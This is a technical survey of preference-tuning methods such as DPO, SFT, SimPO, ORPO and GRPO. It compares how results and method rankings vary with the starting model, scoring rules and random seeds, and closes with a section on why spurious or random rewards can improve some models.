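DPO did better than SFT on both chat models and worse on both base models. LLaMA-1 also scored lower after DPO than after SFT on MMLU (33.9% against 35.5%) and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks (31.1% against 32.6%). Vicuna scored higher on both after DPO. When the researchers repeated the experiment without compressing the models' weights to save memory, the AlpacaEval differences went in the same direction.

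The evidence that DPO is bad for LLaMA-1 is weaker than it looks, though. The AlpacaEval gap is about 32 wins to 23 out of 805 questions. With the helpful part of HH-RLHF, DPO scored higher, 2.2% to 0.4%. It also gave LLaMA-1 better toxicity scores than SFT did in five of six comparisons.

The study also gives scores for the two Mistral models before tuning. DPO on the harmless part of HH-RLHF cut the base model's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 39.5% to 14.9%, a loss of 24.6 points. The chat version lost only 0.7 points, from 38.5% to 37.8%. On MMLU, the base model lost 10.6 points and the chat version lost 0.8. Many of the preferred answers in this dataset decline to help, which may be why training on it did so much damage to a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

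With the other three preference datasets, scores on BIG-Bench Hard changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points for both models. The starting model therefore made a large difference with only one of the four datasets.

The toxicity results depended on the dataset as well as the starting model. A classifier scored the models' answers to provocative prompts, with higher scores meaning less toxic answers. DPO on the helpful part of BeaverTails lowered the Mistral base model's score from 1.3 to −9.4, while the chat version's score rose from 1.3 to 2.2. DPO on either part of HH-RLHF raised the base model's score to 3.2. HH-RLHF therefore made the base model less toxic but ruined its reasoning, while the helpful part of BeaverTails made it more toxic but left its reasoning intact. Testing only one dataset would have given a misleading account of how this model responds to DPO.

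The researchers suggest, without testing it directly, that DPO relies on the model to act as its own reward model and that base models are bad at this. Another possible explanation is that a base model starts out giving chat-style answers a low probability, and DPO can optimize its objective without making them likely. Either explanation would support the researchers' advice to use SFT before DPO.

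### Gains across model families

Pan and colleagues followed that order, and Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, started from released chat models. Both studies introduced new methods, but they also ran ordinary DPO for comparison and reported untuned scores, so we can see how much DPO added to each starting model.

The first test, AlpacaEval 2, compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its figures below are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. The second, Arena-Hard, has 500 mostly technical prompts and compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4. "Public" means the model trained on the published UltraFeedback pairs, and "own" means it wrote new answers to the UltraFeedback prompts.

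| Study | Starting model | Preference data | AlpacaEval 2, before → after DPO | Gain | Arena-Hard, before → after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B after SFT | Public | 6.1 → 10.5 | +4.4 | 2.1 → 10.6 | +8.5 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Own | 19.0 → 36.3 | +17.3 | 18.5 → 30.6 | +12.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | Public | 18.6 → 24.8 | +6.2 | 9.4 → 33.1 | +23.7 |
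| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Own | 31.2 → 52.2 | +21.0 | 55.9 → 62.9 | +7.0 |
| Tang and Feng | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Own | 24.8 → 41.2 | +16.5 | 23.6 → 32.6 | +9.0 |
| | Gemma-2-9B-it | Own | 46.7 → 58.0 | +11.3 | 43.3 → 59.9 | +16.6 |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Own | 14.5 → 23.3 | +8.8 | 10.8 → 16.8 | +6.0 |

The two studies used different judges, so comparing rows within a study is safer than comparing them between studies. Every model improved on both tests, but in each study a different model improved most on each test. Of Pan and colleagues' four models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained the most on AlpacaEval 2 and the least on Arena-Hard. In Tang and Feng's experiments, Llama gained the most on AlpacaEval 2 and Gemma gained the most on Arena-Hard.

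Answer length explains part of this. Pan and colleagues' SFT version of Qwen wrote short answers, and DPO doubled their average length. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already wrote long answers, and DPO lengthened them by only about 12%. Without the length adjustment, the SFT version's gain on AlpacaEval 2 would be 15.3 points instead of 6.2. Arena-Hard win rates don't include this adjustment, so some of the 23.7-point gain there may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers. Some may also come from better answers, since a very short answer can leave out things the user needs.

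The fairest comparison in the table is between the two models that Pan and colleagues prepared with SFT. Both had the same SFT data, public preference pairs and value of β, with slightly different learning rates. DPO raised Qwen's Arena-Hard score by 15.2 points more than Llama's. But it multiplied the odds of a win by about 4.8 for Qwen and 5.5 for Llama, so most of the difference in point gains comes from Qwen's higher starting score. Even in this comparison, the models differ in size as well as family.

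The chat models in the table did not share exactly the same recipe. Each model trained on its own best and worst answers, as in Meng and colleagues' Instruct experiments, so a better starting model had better answers to learn from. Pan and colleagues also tuned the hyperparameters separately for each model, and chose a β of 0.05 for the Llama chat model and 0.01 for the Qwen one. The gains are therefore a good guide to what a developer could expect from applying the same procedure to another model, but not to the effect of the model alone.

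Some of the smaller differences may also be noise. Tang and Feng give 95% confidence intervals for Arena-Hard, mostly about two points either side of the score. If the errors are independent, chance could explain the 3-point difference between Llama's gain and Mistral's, but not the 7.6-point difference between Gemma's and Llama's. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the evaluation, and results could also vary if the same model were trained again.

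In Tang and Feng's results, the starting model affected final scores on AlpacaEval 2 much more than the method did. Final scores after DPO spanned 34.7 points across the three starting models, while those of nine existing methods on Llama spanned 13.1 points. But the gains from DPO spanned only 7.7 points across the models, less than the 13.1-point spread across methods. On Arena-Hard, gains varied more across models (10.6 points) than across methods (7.7 points). With only three models, these ranges are rough, but they suggest that the starting model and the method can affect the gain by similar amounts.

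### A finding that carried over

The main result of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* held up well on a second starting model. The paper tested whether a model could learn from preference pairs in which neither answer was better than what it could already write. For prompts from Tülu 3's preference data, it used answers from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct as the preferred ones and answers from the 1.5B version as the rejected ones. It used no judge and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. The original Tülu 3 data used answers from much larger models, rated by GPT-4o.

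Tülu-3-8B-SFT was first trained on the cheap preference pairs, and the same approach was then tried on OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The table compares each model's average score over 11 benchmarks after training on the cheap pairs with its average after training on its original preference data.

| Starting model | Untuned | Cheap pairs | Gain | Original data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 63.4 | +6.2 | 63.0 | +5.8 |
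| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 50.0 | 55.0 | +5.0 | 54.8 | +4.8 |

On both models, the cheap pairs did about as well as the expensive data. The differences of 0.4 and 0.2 points are too small to show that the cheap pairs were better, but both results support the practical conclusion that developers could do without the stronger models. The gain differed by only 1.2 points between the two models, even though OLMo started 7.2 points lower.

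The average hides variation between benchmarks. On the competition problems in MATH, Tülu gained 11.4 points and OLMo only 4.7. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, they gained 7.4 and 7.1. A researcher who had tested only one of these benchmarks might have concluded that the method depended on the starting model heavily (MATH) or not at all (GSM8K).

This was a fairly easy test. The two base models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, come from different developers, but both starting models had already been through SFT, and the original preference datasets were built in nearly the same way. The recipe was not identical, though, because the researchers took the prompts for OLMo from OLMo 2's own preference data. The finding was not peculiar to Tülu, but the test leaves open whether the same data would help a much weaker model or one with no SFT.

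Other experiments in the study suggest where the approach might stop working. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the preferred answers, Tülu gained only 2.1 points, less than the quality gap between the paired answers would have predicted. The researchers suspect this was because the 1.5B model was much weaker than Tülu, scoring 11.4 points lower on average. At the other extreme, pairing answers from the 72B Qwen model with answers from the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. They suggest this happened because both answers were much better than Tülu's own, so training made Tülu less likely to write some good answers. If they are right, a dataset that suits one starting model could be too weak or too strong for another, but they ran these comparisons only on Tülu.

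### When the maker has already tuned the model

A gain over a released chat model measures something different from a gain over a base or SFT model, because the chat model's maker has often already tuned it on preferences. Tang and Feng note, for example, that Meta used DPO for Llama 3, so running DPO on a Llama 3 chat model adds another round. The reference model in that run already reflects Meta's preference tuning, so the penalty for moving away from it helps preserve what Meta trained into it. Researchers without Meta's preference data can't tell how much their own data repeat it.

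It is hard to predict whether this earlier tuning will make later gains larger or smaller. Llama-3.2-3B gained 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when Pan and colleagues started from their own SFT version, and 17.3 when they started from Meta's chat version. In the Delta Learning experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version gained less than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which is built on the same base model (0.6 points on average, compared with 6.2). The two versions trained on different preference data in both cases, and the Delta Learning averages also cover different sets of benchmarks.

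A clean test would give both versions the same preference data and record their scores before and after. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, did the first part. They trained SFT and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the public UltraFeedback pairs, and took the hyperparameters for existing methods from the papers that introduced them. These are the scores after DPO:

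| Base model | Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT version | 22.5 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat version | 45.9 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT version | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Chat version | 32.6 | 17.0 |

The chat versions finished ahead on both tests, by as much as 23 points. After a separate round of DPO on safety data, they also gave harmless answers more often (96.1% against 83.1% for Llama, and 99.1% against 95.5% for Mistral). But the results table has no scores for the models before DPO. The chat versions may have been just as far ahead then. If so, the starting model changed the final score but not the gain from DPO.

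## Does the best preference-tuning method change with the starting model?

The best method can change with the starting model, but the evidence is weaker than some published claims suggest. The best-supported finding is that supervised fine-tuning tends to do better on weaker starting models and direct preference optimization (DPO) on stronger ones. Among preference-tuning methods, many reported changes in ranking are small enough to be chance, or disappear when researchers score the same answers differently.

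### Nine methods from four starting models

When Meng and colleagues introduced SimPO in 2024, they compared it with eight other methods from four starting models. Two were versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that they had put through SFT themselves, and two were the chat versions that Mistral AI and Meta had released. Besides SimPO, DPO and KTO, they tested:

- R-DPO, a version of DPO with a penalty on long answers
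- IPO, which uses a squared loss to aim for a fixed margin between the two answers
- CPO and ORPO, which drop the reference model and also train the model to imitate the preferred answer
- RRHF and SLiC-HF, two ranking losses that include the same kind of imitation.

The table gives each method's rank among the nine. The first number is its rank on AlpacaEval 2, by length-controlled win rate, and the second is its rank on Arena-Hard.

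| Method | Mistral, SFT version | Llama, SFT version | Mistral, chat version | Llama, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| R-DPO | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 9 | 2 / 2 |
| DPO | 3 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 7 | 3 / 3 |
| ORPO | 4 / 6 | 7 / 6 | 5= / 3 | 8 / 9 |
| KTO | 5 / 9 | 5 / 5 | 5= / 6 | 5 / 7 |
| IPO | 6 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 9 / 8 | 4 / 4 |
| RRHF | 7 / 8 | 8 / 7 | 4 / 5 | 6 / 6 |
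| SLiC-HF | 8 / 5 | 6 / 8 | 7 / 4 | 9 / 8 |
| CPO | 9 / 7 | 9 / 9 | 8 / 1 | 7 / 5 |

SimPO ranked first on AlpacaEval 2 with every starting model, and DPO and R-DPO always took the next two places. The order of the other methods varied more. IPO, for example, was fourth on both Llama models but last on the Mistral chat version.

The two SFT versions allow the cleanest comparison because they were trained on the same SFT data and preference pairs. The methods' rankings on the two models have a correlation of 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.68 on Arena-Hard, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. A developer who had tested only Mistral would have known which method to try first on Llama, but could easily have been wrong about the order of the middle-ranked methods.

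The method rankings for the chat versions are much less similar on Arena-Hard, with a correlation of −0.27. R-DPO, DPO and IPO came second, third and fourth on Llama but took the last three places on Mistral. However, each chat model generated the answers in its own training pairs, so the preference data also differed.

Answer length explains the most striking change, CPO's rise to first place on the Mistral chat version. On Arena-Hard, CPO beat DPO by 6.3 points on that model but lost by 3.8 points on the Llama chat version. Arena-Hard has no penalty for length, and Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO beat DPO on the Mistral chat version by 28.8% to 24.9% before the length adjustment but lost by 23.8% to 26.8% after it. With the adjustment, DPO beat CPO on all four starting models.

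SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced SimPO, but that paper reports thorough tuning of every competing method, which makes the result more credible than if only SimPO had been tuned.

### A reported reversal between 1.5B and 7B

Li makes a much stronger claim in a single-author preprint from March 2026, reporting "a complete ranking inversion driven by model scale". Li argues that earlier comparisons could not have found such an inversion. According to Li, Spangher and colleagues tested 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs in 2025, but at only one model size. Li also says that two comparisons from 2024, by Ivison and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues (*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*), covered only two or three algorithms each. Ivison and colleagues tested DPO directly against PPO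 on a single 13B model.

Li ran eight algorithms on four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct. Three of the algorithms are forms of GRPO. SGRPO computes its loss for each token, while GSPO and CISPO work with whole answers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, counting an answer as correct only if it appears in one exact format.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
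| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |
| GSPO | 19.9% | 39.6% | not run | not run |
| CISPO | 0.2% | 5.2% | not run | not run |

The ranking of the five methods that train on stored answers almost completely reverses between 1.5B and 7B parameters. Of the ten pairs of methods, only IPO and KTO keep their order. SimPO was 15.7 points below SFT at 1.5B and 9.4 points above it at 7B.

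But this ranking is incomplete. SGRPO was the best method at 1.5B, but Li did not run it at 3B or 7B because each run needed two GPUs, so we can't tell whether it would have kept its lead. SimPO was the worst method at 1.5B only among the five that use stored answers, since CISPO failed badly at both sizes where Li tried it.

SGRPO's results do suggest a separate change with size. It scored 1.5 points below DPO at 0.5B and 8.9 points above it at 1.5B. Li attributes this to the larger model writing enough correct solutions to learn from, which fits the earlier account of informative groups but is probably only part of the reason. Li used groups of four answers, so if the untuned scores are a fair guide to success rates, about 58% of groups would already be informative at 0.5B, compared with 77% at 1.5B. The test prompts also differed, with no worked examples at 0.5B and eight at 1.5B.

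Li updated all the weights in the main runs up to 3B, but at 7B used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li also ran three methods with LoRA at 3B. The scores were similar to those from full training, at 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% without for SFT, 16.0% and 14.4% for DPO, and 6.9% in both cases for SimPO. This is some evidence that LoRA was not responsible. However, most answers at 3B failed the format check, which makes differences hard to detect at that size, and Li had no 7B run with full training to compare.

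The preference data also changed with model size, because each model generated its own attempts. All four models are from the Qwen family, which responds unusually to some reward signals, as the next section explains.

### How scoring changes the order

Li also scored the answers with a flexible rule that accepts other formats. The table compares the two rules. Its 1.5B figures come from Li's original runs and differ a little from the averages above.

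| Method | 1.5B, exact format | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, exact format | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 55.6% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 43.1% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the flexible scoring rule, SimPO falls from first place to fourth at 7B, and DPO becomes the best method. SimPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7 points, or about nine of the 1,319 problems. Li's advice to prefer SimPO at 7B and above therefore depends on the scoring rule.

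Li attributes SimPO's high score under the exact-format rule to exceptionally well-formatted answers. But both rules should find a correct answer that is clearly formatted. On at least 64 problems, the exact-format rule accepted SimPO's answer while the flexible rule picked out a different number. This could happen if the model kept writing after giving its answer, which would make its formatting worse than Li suggests.

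The scoring rule matters even more at 3B, where the untuned model scored 10.7% under the exact-format rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. SFT and DPO appeared to improve the model under the exact-format rule, but they lowered its score to 44.3% and 42.9% under the flexible one. SimPO lowered the score under both rules, to 6.9% and 40.6%. Under both rules, SFT scored highest of the three methods, followed by DPO and then SimPO.

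### Settings that suit one model or method

SimPO's poor results at 1.5B may have a simpler cause than model size. For one preference pair, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta d-\gamma)$$

where *d* is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The target margin γ sets how far apart the two answers should be, and training reaches it when *d* equals γ/β. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5, which puts the target for *d* between 0.2 and 0.75. Li's list of settings gives a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, which puts it at 5.

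A *d* of 5 means that the preferred answer's tokens are, on average, about 148 times as likely as the rejected answer's. A model would rarely come close to that ratio. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1, the target ratio is only about 1.6.

This also affects which pairs the model learns from. Suppose the model already separates a pair by a *d* of 2, a ratio of about 7. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1, the loss gives that pair a weight of 0.05 out of 1, so training focuses on harder pairs. With Li's settings, the weight is 0.57, barely lower than the 0.62 for a pair the model can't separate at all.

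A β of 0.1 is common for DPO, where it multiplies a difference in total log-probability. SimPO averages over tokens, so it needs a larger value. Li says the study used published default settings for a wider test of DPO variants, including SimPO, but the only SimPO settings it lists are these. This poor choice of β makes the 1.5B results weak evidence against using SimPO on small models, though it doesn't explain why SimPO did so well at 7B with the same values.

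A method's best settings can also change with the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β improved results on the SFT version of Mistral-7B, while a large value, such as 10, worked better on the Llama chat version. They suggest that keeping a model close to its reference may not help when the reference is weak.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, derive a condition that shows how a fixed β could change the ranking of methods. They study methods that learn from ranked lists of answers and, like DPO, measure the model's progress relative to a reference model. By the earlier formula for the relative probability of two answers, an ideally trained model makes the better answer at least as likely as the worse one only if β is at most Δ/*b*. Here Δ is the learned reward for the better answer minus that for the worse one, and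 *b* is the log of the worse answer's probability divided by the better answer's, both under the reference model.

Suppose β is 0.1, method A learns a Δ of 0.2, and method B learns a Δ of 0.4. If *b* is 1, both methods put the better answer first. If *b* is 3, only method B does. The methods would therefore tie on the first starting model, and B would win on the second. Lowering β to 0.05 would make both methods put the better answer first on both models.

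A learning rate that suits only some models may have caused the largest failure in another comparison. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to apply six methods to three released chat models, and measured quality on MT-Bench, where a language model scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
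|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

ORPO lowered the Llama model's score by 4.2 points and the Qwen model's by 1.9, but hardly changed SmolLM's. These differences between models are far too large to be chance in the scoring. But Sinha and colleagues used the same settings for all three models, and ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, KTO and SimPO. A lower rate might have prevented the drops. ORPO does not always harm Llama chat models, since it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.5% in earlier experiments by Meng and colleagues. The result therefore shows that SmolLM tolerated these settings better, but not whether ORPO itself suits it better.

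Sinha and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones using only the model's internal activations. DPO and ORPO made the answers harder to distinguish on Llama and Qwen but not on SmolLM, so the same method can have different internal effects on different models. However, the probe results are a poor guide to answer quality. DPO slightly raised the MT-Bench scores of Llama and Qwen, even though it made their answers harder for the probes to distinguish. On SmolLM, KTO made the answers much easier to distinguish, but the MT-Bench score fell slightly.

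### Differences that could be chance

Apart from ORPO's collapse, the MT-Bench results are weak evidence about whether the best method depends on the starting model. PPO scored highest on SmolLM, SimPO on Llama and DPO on Qwen, while SimPO scored lowest on SmolLM. But each score averages only 80 answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of two or three points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale, each average has a standard error of 0.2 to 0.3. On Qwen, the five methods other than ORPO are within 0.11 of each other, which is less than that error.

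Meng and colleagues had already warned that MT-Bench does not distinguish well between methods. When applied to the Llama chat version, the nine methods they compared scored between 6.7 and 7.0 on MT-Bench, while their AlpacaEval 2 win rates ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%.

Li's results also contain more random variation than they first appeared to. Researchers usually repeat training with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples, to see how much the result varies. Li found that a bug had kept that order the same for every seed, so runs of the same method were usually identical. After fixing the bug, Li repeated all five stored-answer methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7% and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%, but the five methods ranked the same as before. At 3B, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

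Li did not repeat the 7B runs, so the zero variation the paper reports for several of them is a product of the bug. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B is 2.0 points even under the exact-format rule. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs, so it is uncertain which of the two is better at 7B. DPO's lead over SFT is 7.4 points under the exact-format rule and 4.7 under the flexible one, so chance is a much less likely explanation for it.

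The same caution applies to Li's claim that rankings change between tests. At 1.5B, SimPO rose from last place to second among five methods on MATH, but all five MATH scores were between 26.5% and 27.0%. Each has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods reliably.

Li's largest experiment used more repetition, comparing 20 versions of DPO, including the original, on the 1.5B model with five seeds each. With that many comparisons, one or two variants are likely to look better by luck, so Li used a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter as their number grows. The original averaged 49.8%. ORPO did best, at 53.9%, but its *p*-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than the original, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

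Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO, but the test is too weak to support this. The paper says that five seeds were enough to detect a one-point difference with 80% probability. That cannot be right, because ORPO's 4.1-point lead failed to reach the threshold. With the typical variation in these runs, a variant would have needed a true advantage of seven or eight points to have an 80% chance of reaching it. Several variants could be a few points better than DPO without the test detecting it.

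Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, apparently because of the bug. It is unclear why the accuracy of every variant still differs between seeds, since identical runs should have produced identical accuracy.

All these runs used one model, but ORPO's results in other studies suggest that the ranking of the variants may depend on the starting model. ORPO ranked first of 20 on Qwen 1.5B, scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models in the 2024 comparison, and severely degraded a 3B Llama model in 2026. But these studies also used different data, tests and settings, so the starting model may not explain the differences.

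### Repeated runs on several base models

Haldar and colleagues ran experiments that make some of these problems easier to rule out. They started from base models, used the same training data for each, and trained the models in their ranking tests with five seeds. For each of 1,675 prompts, they collected answers from five sources, mostly Qwen chat models of different sizes, and used a reward model to rank the five answers.

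They compared four methods that learn from the whole ranking. PL-DPO extends DPO to ranked lists, and Mallows-RCPO is an earlier method by Tang and Feng. The two new methods, f-RPO-TV and f-RPO-RKL, raise the probability of higher-ranked answers relative to lower-ranked ones, and differ in how they measure the distance between the two groups. The table gives the share of 805 AlpacaEval prompts on which a judge preferred the tuned model's answer to that of its own untuned base model.

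| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO-TV | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| f-RPO-RKL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| PL-DPO | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |

The four methods ranked in the same order on three of the four models. On Gemma, the top two swapped places, but the 3.3-point gap between them was only about one and a half times its standard error, so the swap could be chance. The size of the gaps changed much more than the order. f-RPO-TV beat PL-DPO by 25.9 points on the 3B Llama model and by 6.7 on the 8B one. A developer who chose the top method on any one model would have had one of the best two for the others, but a poor idea of how much the choice mattered there.

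These results favour the two methods the researchers invented. Every method and model used the same learning rate and a β of 0.1, so better settings for PL-DPO or Mallows-RCPO might have narrowed the gaps.

The ranking tests showed a clearer reversal. The researchers gave each tuned model five existing answers to a prompt and checked whether it assigned the highest average probability per token to the best one. Random guessing would pick the best answer 20% of the time.

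| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| f-RPO-RKL | 27.3% | 29.8% |
| f-RPO-TV | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| PL-DPO | 24.7% | 30.5% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 24.1% | 29.8% |

f-RPO-TV beat PL-DPO by 2.1 points at 1.5B and lost to it by 2.1 at 7B. Both differences are more than five times the standard error across the five seeds, so luck in training is a very unlikely explanation.

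Luck in the choice of test prompts is harder to rule out, because there were only 369 prompts and 2.1 points is about eight of them. Training with more seeds doesn't help, since every run is tested on the same prompts. The reversal also depends on the measure. When Haldar and colleagues compared the model's order for all five answers with the correct order, f-RPO-TV beat PL-DPO at both sizes, with average rank correlations of 0.13 against 0.05 at 1.5B and 0.49 against 0.45 at 7B. So f-RPO-TV seems to have been better at ordering the whole list on both models, but worse at picking the best answer on the larger one.

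The study also compared PL-DPO with ordinary DPO, which learned from pairs of answers. PL-DPO had the higher average rank correlation on Qwen models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B, although at 1.5B the difference was within the variation between seeds.

### SFT and preference tuning

The reversal between SFT and DPO is better supported than any reversal among the preference methods, because different studies found similar patterns. In Li's results, SFT beat DPO at 1.5B and lost to it at 7B under both scoring rules. Under the flexible rule, SFT led by 5.8 points at 1.5B and trailed by 4.7 at 7B. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* found a similar pattern among 7B models. On AlpacaEval, with one of its datasets, SFT did better on two base models and DPO did better on their chat versions.

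One likely reason is that SFT teaches a model to imitate its training answers, so it helps only if those answers are better than what the model already writes. With preference tuning, the model can still learn from the difference between two answers when both are worse than its own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* found that training two Llama chat models on weaker models' answers lowered their scores with SFT but not with DPO.

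Li's experiment fits it too but doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data. SFT used the reference solutions that come with GSM8K, while the preference methods used the model's own attempts. Before tuning, the 1.5B model solved 31% of the test problems and the 7B model solved 76%, so the reference solutions may have helped the 1.5B model a lot and the 7B model only a little. Li also used the same learning rate for every run, which may have been too low for SFT with LoRA to change the 7B model enough, although DPO gained 8.0 points at that rate.

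If DPO overtakes SFT mainly because of the quality of the training answers, the model size at which it does so isn't fixed. SFT on better example solutions than GSM8K's might still outperform DPO at 7B.

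## Why do some models improve even when the reward is random or wrong?

Random or wrong rewards can improve a model that already has useful abilities but does not use them consistently. Researchers disagree about how this happens, and no single explanation fits all the results. The experiments use RLVR on maths and logic problems, where a program gives the rewards and no human preferences are involved. They are still relevant to RLHF because both kinds of training use the same optimisers, and because researchers can control exactly how much information the program's rewards carry. In ordinary RLHF, nobody knows how much of a reward model's score is right, so it is hard to tell whether the model learned something from the reward or could already do it.

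### Five rewards and ten models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten Qwen, Llama and OLMo models on maths problems for 300 steps, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They changed only the rule for awarding a point. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, before training.

| Reward | Which answers earn a point | Gain on MATH-500 |
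|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the true answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match the most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with a 50% chance | +21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in an answer box | +13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. The usual theory predicts no gain at all. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, explain, errors in the reward shrink the learning signal by a factor of

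$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that earn a point and ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that don't. A coin flip makes both errors half the time, so J is zero and the model should drift aimlessly.

The probability of a reward had little effect on the model's final score. Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random with a probability of 70%, 30% or 0.1%, and each setting eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, with 16 answers per prompt, only about one prompt in 63 gives the model anything to learn from. When no answer could earn a reward, the model didn't change.

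Other model families responded very differently. The two OLMo 2 models gained substantially only from correct rewards, and spurious rewards usually left the Llama models level or made them worse. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found a similar contrast using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every answer earns the same reward. These are their MATH-500 scores:

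| Starting model | Before | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |

The two models in this comparison differ in earlier tuning as well as in family, because the Qwen model is a base model and the Llama model is a chat version. Earlier tuning seems to affect the results too. When Shao and colleagues tried models that had already been through reinforcement learning, almost none of the rewards improved them much.

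The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and about 10 from each of the format, incorrect and random rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study, rewards other than the correct one changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so even 4.5 points equals just one or two problems.

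### Clipping

The original version of *Spurious Rewards* suggested that GRPO's clipping rule might explain the gains from random rewards. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised the paper and made this their main explanation.

GRPO can update the model several times using the same batch of answers. For each token, it tracks the ratio *R* between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping cancels updates that would push this ratio further outside a set range, here 0.8 to 1.2. With random rewards, a token is as likely to be in an answer with a positive advantage as in one with a negative advantage, which has these effects:

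| Ratio *R* | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises probability | No update | Upward |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises probability | Lowers probability | None |
| Above 1.2 | No update | Lowers probability | Downward |

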